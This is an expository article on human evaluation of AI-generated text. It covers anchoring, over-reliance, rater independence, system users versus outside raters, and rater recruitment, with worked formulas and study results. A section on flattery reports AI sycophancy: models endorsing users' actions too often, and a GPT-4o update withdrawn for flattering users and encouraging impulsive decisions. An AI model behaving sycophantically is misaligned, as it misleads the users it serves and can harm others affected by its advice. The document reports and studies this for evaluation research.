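# Anchoring and independence in human evaluation of AI-generated text

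## What human evaluation measures, and what independence means

Human evaluation of AI-generated text means asking people to judge what an AI system has written and treating their judgements as the standard for the system. These raters, also called annotators or assessors, may judge a translation, a long report, or just a label that classifies a comment as hateful or harmless. Their judgements are easily influenced. A rater who has already seen the model's own answer or a colleague's score may judge differently than they would have alone.

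Researchers ask people to evaluate generated text because most writing has no answer key. A program can check whether a sum is right, but not whether a summary leaves out the point that mattered. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, so a good translation that uses different words scores badly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods of 3,334 papers on natural language generation (NLG) from 2020 to 2025, and found automatic measures in about 95% of them. The share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period, while the share using LLM judges, large language models that rate outputs in place of a person, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The usual reason for using LLM judges, repeated in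 *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), is that human judgements are good but expensive and hard to collect in bulk.

The time human evaluation takes depends on the task. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to rank unlabelled work by AI systems and human experts on realistic assignments from 44 occupations. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The study used human judgement for its older purpose, comparing systems. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

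Researchers now also use human evaluation to check LLM judges. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automatic grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Agreement between experts serves as a ceiling, since we can't expect a grader to agree with people more than they agree with each other. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts and scans, the corresponding figures are 96.2% and 99.8%. Much of the difference between the two studies probably arises because *MKA*'s criteria state the expected value or property, while asking which report is better leaves room for taste.

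An error in the human labels does more harm when they are used to validate an LLM judge, because a few hundred judgements certify a judge that may then score many thousands of outputs. Yet Yang and colleagues found that only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an LLM judge against people.

### Rating formats

The simplest format is a yes/no judgement. For example, one MKA task asks for a two-sheet workbook on staff movements between departments, and a rater could be asked whether the file has two sheets. One such answer is weak evidence of the workbook's overall quality, so Singh and colleagues split each task into an average of 71 criteria, weighted by importance.

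Scoring text on a scale requires a rater to judge more at once. The scale may have a few steps or run from 0 to 100. For example, a rater might read a German translation beside its English source and give it 70. Scoring is quick and needs little training, but the scores vary so much that researchers have to collect many of them.

In a comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. An accountant, for example, might choose between two audit memos. The annual machine translation campaign WMT switched to ranking in 2008 because it took less effort than scoring and raters agreed more. It moved to 0–100 scores in 2017. A comparison does not show whether either output is good unless one of them is of known quality, like the human expert's work in GDPval.

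*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol that combines detailed error marking with an overall score. The rater marks every faulty stretch of a translation as a minor or major error, then scores the whole translation from 0 to 100. In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German using a verb for entering data. The rater marked the verb and gave the translation 70.

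Why ask for a score at all, once the errors are on the page? An older protocol, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), does compute it:

score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

Two major errors give a score of −10. If the same passage appears twice with the same errors, the score drops to −20, although the translation is no worse. Letting the rater choose the final score avoids this. In a trial on 12 translation systems and one human translation, the new protocol ranked 74 of the 78 possible pairs in the same order as WMT's expert MQM campaign, and a repeat run of MQM did equally well.

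A human rating reflects the annotation format and the rater as well as the text. In the same trial, two groups of raters followed the same error-span instructions on the same texts, but one marked 0.45 errors per segment and the other marked 1.00. WMT's experts, using MQM, had marked 3.37. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap between their own MQM run and WMT's mainly to the annotators.

### Anchoring and over-reliance

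That protocol has raters mark errors before scoring so that their own reading of the text will guide the score. When a value supplied by someone else influences the score, psychologists call the effect anchoring.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, observed that people often estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. Different starting points therefore lead to different estimates, each biased towards its starting point. They called this anchoring. In their best-known experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got the number 10, and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

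People had no reason to think the wheel's number was informative about the United Nations. A capable model's score does carry information, so a sensible rater who wants the right answer should move some way towards it. Anchoring on a model's answer therefore isn't always a mistake by the rater, but it is still a problem for an evaluation, which needs to measure what the rater would have said without seeing that answer.

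Over-reliance is narrower, and always an error. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a feeling and over-reliance as a behavior, in which a person adopts a system's output when it is wrong or delegates a decision unwisely. Many studies call this automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that term for relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The EU's AI Act, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines, similarly describes it as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For evaluation, it helps to add the condition that the rater would have avoided the mistake without the system's suggestion.

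Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. This shift towards the AI's figure is anchoring, whatever the true share is. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells. If the true share is 22%, the pathologist's first estimate correctly put the sample below that threshold and the revised one wrongly put it above, which is over-reliance. If the true share is 35%, the same shift corrected a mistake.

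Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, ran this experiment with 28 pathology experts, who judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI estimate in view. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, about 7%, experts changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, they corrected a wrong answer after seeing a right estimate. Answers tended to move towards the AI's estimate whether that made them better or worse. The 7% may somewhat overstate over-reliance, because nobody judged the images twice without the AI, and experts would presumably have changed some answers on a second unaided look too.

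Many ratings of text have no such threshold and no agreed correct answer. When raters score a paragraph's fluency from 0 to 100, for example, researchers cannot tell which scores are wrong, so they cannot count cases of over-reliance. They can still measure anchoring by comparing raters who saw a number with raters who did not.

### Independence from the model, from other raters and from the developer

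"Independent" is a common word in descriptions of evaluations, and it can refer to quite different things.

Raters are independent of a model's predictions when they judge a text without seeing the model's label or score for it. If the study is checking an LLM judge, the judge's score must also be hidden. A study loses this independence when annotators correct a model's suggested labels and the researchers then grade the model against the corrected labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, call that practice "not standard or advisable", but expect it to become more common as more systems have people review a model's labels. By contrast, the graders in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) wrote their own checklist and graded each answer before they could open the automatic checklist and grade.

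Replacing human evaluators with an LLM judge does not remove anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found that earlier scores shift an LLM judge's ratings even when those scores appear only as background data. On one set of industry data, an earlier wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and flipped about 10% of correct verdicts.

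Independence from other raters means that each rater's mistakes are that rater's own. Two graders lose it when the second reads the first one's score before giving a score. The cost is easy to compute. If each rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters correlate at ρ, then the average of n ratings has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With five raters and unrelated errors, the variance of their average rating is 0.2σ². With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.6σ², so the five raters are about as informative as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the variance below half that of a single rater. People tend not to notice this effect of correlated errors. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that redundant information makes predictions less accurate than independent information of the same quality does, yet makes people more confident in them.

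Raters can lose this independence without meeting. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) discusses pre-annotation, in which a machine fills in a label and people approve or correct it. If several people start from the same pre-filled label, their agreement may make the final labels look better than they are, because part of that agreement comes from the shared starting point.

Independence from the developer depends on who picks the tasks, hires and instructs the raters, and decides what to publish. A study lacks it when a company pays experts to compare its new model with a rival's and decides afterwards whether to publish the result. OpenAI created GDPval, recruited the graders and included its own models in the comparison. A rival's model scored highest, which is some reassurance about the grading but doesn't make the study independent. Google DeepMind built MKA but used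 an OpenAI model as the automatic judge and left the public leaderboard to an outside firm, Artificial Analysis. The outside firm runs the test, but Google DeepMind still chose the tasks and wrote the criteria.

A study can have any one of these kinds of independence without the others. The three experts who graded each MKA deliverable worked separately and did not know which model had produced it, but the developer organised the evaluation. A university group with no stake in any product can still show its raters the model's labels.

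### Why an accurate label may be no evidence

It is tempting to think that independence matters only because dependent labels are worse. Often they are better.

A model that labels comments as hateful or harmless might get 90% of them right. A rater who copies all its labels also gets 90% right, but the model scores 100% when graded against that rater. It would still score 100% if it got only 60% or 10% right. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The copied labels match the model's whether or not the model is accurate, so the match is not evidence of accuracy.

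Now take a weaker rater who works alone and gets 80 in every 100 right, with mistakes that have nothing to do with the model's. With only two labels to choose from, the rater and the model match when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

For a model that gets 60 right, the figure is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Agreement now falls as the model gets worse, so it tells us something. Anyone who knows the rater's own accuracy can even work backwards to the model's: (0.74 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9. These labels contain twice as many errors as the copied ones, and they are the ones that can test the model. (The sum does depend on unrelated mistakes. If the same comments confuse both rater and model, agreement rises and the model looks better than it is.)

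Real raters sometimes copy the suggestions they see. Schroeder and colleagues compared the same GPT-4 labels for themes in conversations with two sets of human labels. GPT-4's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and spurious labels, was 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The higher score doesn't show whether the assisted labels were better or worse than the unassisted ones.

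AI assistance did improve the pathologists' estimates. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.55 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.74 when they could see the AI's estimate. That improvement is good for patients, but the assisted estimates would be nearly useless for evaluating the AI, because its estimate had influenced them almost as much as the pathologists' own first judgements had. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring both the pathologists and the AI against cell annotations that came with the image collections.

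Independent labels can still be wrong. Raters working alone get tired, misread instructions and overlook errors that a specialist would mark. A researcher can find out how often that happens by having a specialist review a sample. But the researcher can't detect copying this way, because a copied label looks the same as one the rater reached alone.

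## Choosing between system users and outside raters

Before recruiting raters, researchers have to decide whether to measure how well a system served its user or how good its text is. For example, if a chatbot plans a weekend in Lisbon for a couple with a toddler, the parent who asked for the plan knows whether it fits around the child's naps and how many messages it took to get. A stranger who reads the plan later knows neither, but can take the time to check whether the museum in the plan is open on Mondays.

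System users, or first-party evaluators, judge a system from their own experience of using it. Outside raters, or third-party evaluators, judge the record without having used the system. Only system users can say whether a system was pleasant, easy to use or worth going back to. Outside raters can usually say whether a text is true, complete and well written, and they may be better at it than system users, especially if they know the subject. The choice is harder for questions in between, such as whether an answer was helpful or a conversation satisfactory. Researchers often put these to outside raters because it is cheaper. Any number of people can read the same logged conversation, while each system user has to spend time on the system first.

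### Comparing both groups on the same conversations

Outside raters can miss differences that were obvious to the person chatting. *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (He, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which crowd workers chatted with an unseen partner to find the one friend who appeared on both of their private lists. The partner was another worker, a program with hand-written rules, or one of two neural networks, DynoNet and StanoNet. Workers rated their partner from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind they had. At least five outside raters then read each conversation and rated the partner on the same qualities.

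| Chat partner | Cooperation, rated by partners | Cooperation, rated by outsiders | Human-likeness, rated by partners | Human-likeness, rated by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DynoNet | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Rule-based program | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| StanoNet | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

Partners found DynoNet significantly more cooperative than the rule-based program, and their biggest complaint about the program was that it didn't listen or understand. Outside raters gave both systems 3.9 for cooperativeness. But outside raters could judge correctness better because they could see the other side's list, while partners had to guess whether its statements were true. The outside raters gave their highest correctness score, 4.4, to the rule-based program, which never stated anything false.

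Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for conversational search in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. Over 45 days from November 2021, 51 users brought their own questions, and 25 people acted as the search system because the software of the time wasn't good enough. Users rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Groups of three outside raters then judged conversations from the same collection and were told to put themselves in the user's place. Their median rating matched the user's in only a third of conversations. Much of the mismatch came from confusion between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and merging the two grades raised agreement to 62%.

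A harder test is to predict from outside ratings which of two conversations the same user preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. Chu and colleagues found that averaging the outside raters' scores for individual replies gave the right answer 67% of the time, and their best statistical model was right 70% of the time. Averaging the user's own scores for the replies was right 87% of the time.

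Users and outside raters can also differ because they answer different questions. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked people to correct summaries written by four language models of the GPT-3 generation. These users found TextDavinci the most helpful and changed its summaries the least. Outside raters preferred a smaller model, TextBabbage, and judged 89% of its summaries consistent with the source, against 65% for TextDavinci. However, the study did not ask the outside raters about helpfulness. TextBabbage copied long stretches of the source, which keeps a summary accurate but does not make it a good draft to edit. In a metaphor-writing task, the two groups also favoured different models, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

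Outside raters are good enough for some purposes. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) collected three outside ratings for each of a set of existing conversations with four chatbots designed to show empathy. For individual conversations, the outside ratings correlated only weakly with the users' own, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The chatbots' average scores, however, correlated at 0.97. Outside raters are therefore probably sufficient for telling a good chatbot from a bad one, although they were less dependable at putting the chatbots in the right order. The users in this study were acting out emotions assigned by researchers, so they had less private knowledge than someone with a real problem.

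Part of the gap between the groups is noise. Svikhnushina and Pu's outside raters barely agreed with one another on overall quality. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.11. Ratings that noisy can't correlate strongly with anything. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of n raters has reliability

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

and its correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of that number. Treating alpha as the reliability of one rater, three raters have 3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11) = 0.27, and the ceiling is √0.27 = 0.52. The observed 0.32 would then correspond to about 0.32 / 0.52 = 0.6 for a very large panel. This is rough, and it assumes that the researchers averaged the three ratings, but it suggests that more outside raters would have come a good deal closer to the users. GPT-4, working from detailed instructions,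 reached 0.58 on the same conversations. That may owe more to consistency than to any special insight into how the users felt.

### Results with newer systems

Most of the systems in these experiments are very old by current standards, but a comparison using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 suggests that the gap persisted in newer chatbots, though these two are also well behind today's models. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowd workers chat with the two models, either about an emotional experience of their own or about a topic such as the piano. The workers rated all 314 conversations. For 96 of them, three outside raters also gave scores, again with instructions to judge as if they were the user.

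Users' and outside raters' ratings of how much the user liked the conversation correlated at 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the informational ones. Their ratings of whether the chatbot's style resembled the user's correlated at −0.28 and 0.01, respectively. Low agreement among the outside raters limits how high these correlations could be, and the samples are small. With 50 emotional conversations, the true correlation for liking could be from about −0.1 to 0.4.

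The choice of rater changes what a researcher would conclude from this data. Users who thought the chatbot wrote like them liked the conversation much more (correlations of 0.75 and 0.67), but outside raters' judgments of the style did not correlate significantly with how much users liked it. A designer who asked only outside raters might decide that matching the user's style is a waste of effort. The users' correlations are probably somewhat inflated, since each user answered both questions in one sitting and a good mood would raise both answers.

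Studies from 2026 find that outside raters often disagree even with one another about a user's experience. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) measured reliability on 18 qualities of chatbots that make recommendations. A single outside rater had a reliability of 0.30 for accuracy and for satisfaction, 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for how human the chatbot seemed. By the square-root rule, the correlation between one outsider's rating of humanness and the user's could be at most 0.35. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators read each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system that would satisfy the user more, or called it a tie. They made the same choice for only 47% of the pairs.

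### Why the ratings differ

Users know what they wanted, and their requests often leave some of it out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, compared ratings from a simulated user, which knew the full need behind each request, with ratings from a separate automated judge, which didn't. Two human annotators, who also couldn't see the original task, agreed more with the outside judge, presumably in part because they lacked the same information. But the simulated user's ratings were better at separating successful results from failed ones. A researcher who used the annotators to choose between the two automated raters would have picked the worse one.

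Simulated users can be too generous in their ratings to replace real ones. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), language models playing users gave the top mark for detail 99.7% of the time, while outside annotators gave it 88.9% of the time.

Users also know how much time and effort the exchange took. Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations where the user and the outside raters differed by at least two grades. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. Eight of those users complained that replies were too short to be useful, and three that they were too long. A reply that seems a bit long to an outside rater may make the user give up. Two users said the replies came too slowly, which a reader of the finished transcript wouldn't experience. Another eight gave no reason.

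Outside raters, who have no stake in the task, tend to judge the text itself. In comments from He and colleagues' game, players called their chat partner human-like when it remembered what they had said and helped finish the task. Outside raters looked for informal touches such as "hiya", abbreviations and missing capitals. When outside raters explained their cooperation ratings, they often mentioned frequent questions and prompt answers, and paid less attention to what the questions were about. In one of Numaya and colleagues' examples, a user began formally but gradually became more casual while talking to a chatbot that said "Ah" and "huh". Outside raters gave the similarity of style 4, 4 and 5, while the user gave it 2, perhaps because the user had done the adapting.

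Users can still be poor judges of how much a system helped them. Lee and colleagues gave 350 crowd workers a crossword and one of four language models to consult for half an hour. Users of TextDavinci rated their model significantly more helpful than other users rated theirs on all five puzzles, but their solutions were significantly more accurate on only one, and they did worse on another. TextBabbage's users rated it slightly more helpful than users of Davinci, another of the four models, rated theirs (2.27 against 1.92 out of 5), but they got 47% of letters right, against 55% for Davinci's users. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help. TextBabbage, for example, told one player that the United States won the 2018 World Cup.

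When help can be measured, users' perception of it can't replace the measurement. A crossword has a solution, so the researchers could count letters. There may be no such count for a cover letter or a holiday plan, so the user's impression is hard to check.

### When users reward flattery

Flattery is the clearest case where a user's approval misleads. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. A flattered user may sincerely report that the answer was excellent, so asking for honesty or screening out careless raters won't fix the problem.

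*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how common sycophancy is. Across 11 models, AI systems endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had voted that the writer was at fault, the models said otherwise in 51% of cases.

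They then ran an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a chatbot modified to be sycophantic, and the rest to one modified not to be. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the agreement may have been deserved. But the difference in ratings came from the chatbots' instructions rather than the facts of each dispute.

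Whether outside raters would have done better depends on what they are told to do. In a companion experiment, 804 people read a dilemma based on the Reddit posts, imagined being the person in it and read one reply. They also rated sycophantic replies 9% higher. The Reddit voters, who were judging the dispute and had no reason to take the writer's side, had found the writer at fault. Outside raters who are asked to imagine themselves as the user may therefore favour flattery as the user does, while knowing less about the situation. Asking them to predict what the user would like has the same problem, because raters who predicted perfectly would favour flattery whenever the user does.

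A company can build this mistake into a product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had, among other changes, added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

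Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company went with the response of the users in the trial, and later called that the wrong decision. It had no test for sycophancy that could have resolved the disagreement. The testers weren't strictly outside raters, since they had spent a lot of time talking to the model. But they were judging it against a written description of how it should behave, while the users in the trial were simply using it.

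This account comes from OpenAI, which describes its explanation of the training as an early assessment. The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Evaluations could reasonably do the same. A user asked a week later has had time to find out whether the advice worked, although many users will have forgotten the details or won't reply.

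### The case for each group

The best argument for system users is that some of the facts being measured exist only in their experience. If a user found a chatbot cold, strangers who found it warm don't prove the user wrong. Adding outside raters doesn't solve this, because they can agree with each other and still be wrong about the user. In Chu and colleagues' data, when two outside raters agreed and the third dissented, the user agreed with the dissenter in about a third of cases, even after the researchers merged the grades into satisfied and not satisfied. The usual practice of taking a majority vote discards the dissenting rating.

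This argument is weaker when the "users" are paid to take part. Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Turing*, point out that paid workers earn their money by finishing the conversation, whether or not they get what they asked for. In one recorded example, a worker asked a restaurant system for Eritrean food, then said yes when the system asked whether they wanted any kind of food. Someone who was hungry for Eritrean food would probably have objected. The worker's rating is first-party evidence about the conversation, but it is little evidence of whether the system can find a restaurant. Chu and colleagues' users, who brought their own questions, are much closer to real users.

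The main argument for outside raters is that, unlike users, they can check facts, read the source, and compare several systems' answers to the same request without knowing which system wrote which. Several people can rate one output, so an unusually harsh or generous rater matters less. Each user, by contrast, rates a conversation they helped create. In Lee and colleagues' question-answering task, users gradually worked out how to phrase their requests, some by adding the answer choices and others by typing the start of a sentence for the model to finish. A user who never discovers these techniques may rate the same model lower. Randomly assigning users to systems evens out such differences on average, but it requires many users.

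There is also a moral argument for outside raters when the user isn't the only person affected. If a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend, the friend has an interest in whether the advice is fair, and the user's satisfaction doesn't reflect that interest.

For most evaluations of assistants, it makes sense to ask users about their experience and outside raters about accuracy, and to report the two results separately. Averaging them would let a pleasant manner make up for false statements. If the two groups answer the same question and disagree, the conversations where they differ most are worth reading. Some will contain flattery or a mistake the user missed, and others will contain a need the outside rater didn't know about.

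### Helping outside raters stand in for users

Real users are often unavailable. The conversations may be old, or the users may have agreed to share their logs but not to fill in a questionnaire. The usual remedy is to ask outside raters to judge as the user would, though this gives them no information about what the user needed. Chu and colleagues and Numaya and colleagues both gave this instruction, and their outside raters still differed considerably from the users.

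A better remedy is to tell raters the user's goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows how to do this for ambiguous questions. Annotators played the user and received a note with the context that the user had in mind but left out of the question. They read the transcript and judged whether the user would have ended the conversation at that point. They couldn't see the correct answer, which matters because a real user wouldn't have had it. The evidence that knowing the goal improves ratings is mostly indirect. It comes from the simulated user in PersonaCUABench, and from He and colleagues' outside raters, who could judge truthfulness because they had the list. In a new study, someone has to record the goal when the user starts, before the system's answers can change it.

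The user's next message is easier to give raters, because it is already in the log. Eskenazi and colleagues took 30 exchanges from each of four collections of conversations and rated how well the system's reply had satisfied the user, from 1 to 5, with and without the message that followed. In one exchange, the user asked how hard a climb would be, and the system answered that it was very difficult because there were few places to put one's hands and feet. The answer got a 5 by itself, but the rating fell to 3 once raters saw that the user had replied by asking about something else.

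The four raters agreed more on all four collections when they could see the user's next message. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.36 to 0.62 on calls to a bus information line and from 0.17 to 0.35 on Switchboard, a collection of general conversation. Their scores were higher without the next message in 35% of cases and lower in 19%, so outside raters may be too generous when they can't see how the user reacted. The raters were the paper's four authors, who knew what they hoped to find, and no user confirmed the ratings. A user can also change the subject because the answer was satisfactory. The next message won't help raters detect flattery either, since a flattered user is likely to write back happily.

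Letting raters reconsider their scores is the most expensive aid, and it improved agreement among outside raters far more than their agreement with users. Chu and colleagues first told raters only that they had disagreed, then showed them one another's ratings, and finally had them discuss the remaining cases. For whole conversations, Fleiss' kappa rose from −0.13 to 0.18, then 0.40, then 0.96. The raters' median score matched the user's in 33% of conversations at first, 31% after the first revision and 36% after the second. Revision did little to help raters identify which of two conversations a user preferred, and it sometimes hurt. A single experienced annotator who read the raters' written reasons and decided on a final score came closer to the users than the group discussion did, at much lower cost.

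The first revision, in which raters learn only that someone disagreed, keeps their judgements fairly separate. Once they see each other's scores, their judgements are no longer independent, and a kappa of 0.96 mostly reflects their discussion. Researchers who use revision rounds should keep the original ratings and report agreement based on those.

Raters could also learn a particular user's taste. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) tests automatic evaluators that can consult the same person's ratings of earlier conversations on other tasks. Human raters could do the same with a few examples, which might help them judge things like how long a reply the user will tolerate. The user's scores for the conversation being rated have to stay hidden, or the raters will anchor on them.

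A study can test whichever aids it uses by collecting users' own ratings for a random sample of conversations and correlating them with the outside ratings. Fifty conversations give only a rough estimate of the correlation, with a margin of error of up to about 0.3 either way. Two hundred reduce the margin to about 0.14, which is enough to distinguish raters whose scores correlate strongly with the users' from raters whose scores barely correlate with them.

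## Recruiting outside raters and keeping their judgements separate

Outside raters can be crowd workers, people trained for the task, or experts in the subject. Crowd workers do short online tasks for pay on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or Prolific. They are quick to hire and cheap per rating. Experts are scarcer and charge more, though the price difference shrinks once researchers discard unusable crowd ratings.

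### What each kind of rater can judge

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowd workers and professional translators score the same news translations from 0 to 6. The Chinese-to-English test had ten sets of translations, two of them by people. The professionals ranked the two human sets first and second, while the crowd workers ranked them second and seventh. The crowd workers hardly distinguished between the ten sets, giving them average scores between 4.83 and 5.11. Each segment had only one crowd rating, against three from professionals, but most of the chance error should average out across 2,000 segments.

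A separate group of professionals marked errors using the MQM protocol and produced nearly the same ranking as the professionals who gave simple scores. The choice of raters apparently mattered more than the rating method. In the English-to-German test, one human version paraphrased an existing translation as freely as possible. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, while crowd workers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to rate.

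*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with three English teachers. Both groups rated 200 short stories written by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranges in the table come from repeating the task on three days.

| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt, human | Relevance to prompt, GPT-2 |
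|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both stories together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

GPT-2's stories often stopped following the prompt within a few sentences, so relevance should have been easy to judge. Crowd workers noticed the problem only when they had a human-written story to compare, while the teachers noticed it without one.

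Expertise probably matters more now than it did with GPT-2, because current systems write far better and their remaining faults are harder for an untrained reader to see. Crowd workers also tend to judge a text by its form rather than its content, according to research that *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reviews.

Recent comparisons still show a gap between crowd workers and experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), both groups rated how empathic replies were. Their agreement was low, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33, and crowd workers gave higher average scores on 18 of the 21 aspects of empathy. Unlike the crowd workers, the experts knew particular theories of empathic communication. It isn't obvious that the experts' ratings are the better guide, though. A company building a chatbot for ordinary people would want to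 know whether ordinary people find its replies comforting.

For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, 468 Prolific workers rated 900 replies. Agreement between a single worker and the average of the others was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement between OpenAI's o3 model, acting as an LLM judge, and the workers' average was 0.58. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they read the cases where it disagreed with the workers. They had designed the test, so their view is weaker evidence than the judgement of outside experts would be.

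Sometimes the useful expertise is unrelated to the subject of the text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked freelancers whether each of 60 articles was written by a person or by GPT-4o. Four of them never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing. They identified 57% of the AI articles and mislabelled about half of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. Five who often used such models for writing identified 93% and mislabelled about 4%, without any training. After seeing how well the first of these five did, the researchers recruited four more people with similar habits, who also did well. Frequent use of language models for writing is therefore a promising criterion for recruiting raters, although five people is a small group and newer models may be harder to detect. Such raters may also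 be able to tell which texts are by AI in a study that tries to hide this from them.

Non-experts can do more if researchers change the task to suit them. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, describes projects that switched from asking laypeople to name fish species to asking them which fish looked alike. A similar change should work for some judgements of text. A tax adviser could write a checklist for a memo, and trained raters could then check whether the memo gives the right rate and deadline, though they couldn't judge whether its advice was wise.

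The best choice of raters depends on whose judgement the study is about. For a leaflet on a new medicine, doctors should judge whether it is correct and patients whether it is clear. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also used two panels, 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers, to compare human and AI prose, because expert writers aren't typical of the people who buy books.

### Recruiting, testing and paying raters

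Platforms let researchers filter workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. Karpinska and colleagues found that this filter barely helped. Clients rarely reject anything, so an estimated 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have an approval rate of 98% or higher. Restricting the task to workers in English-speaking countries made more difference.

Asking people about their qualifications is also risky. Beck cites an experiment in which about twice as many respondents said they had an autistic child when the study required one as when it didn't. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowd workers who called themselves English-language experts got 68.5% of cases right. Local students got 80.8%, although so few students took part that the difference could be due to chance.

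A qualification test is a safer way to choose raters than reputation or self-description. Each candidate rates five or ten outputs in which an expert has already found the errors, and the researcher hires those who find enough of them. The support for testing is mostly indirect, in that the other two methods have worked badly. The test should include only errors that anyone can verify. If it rewards candidates for sharing the researcher's taste in prose, the panel will share that taste too, and its agreement will be weaker evidence.

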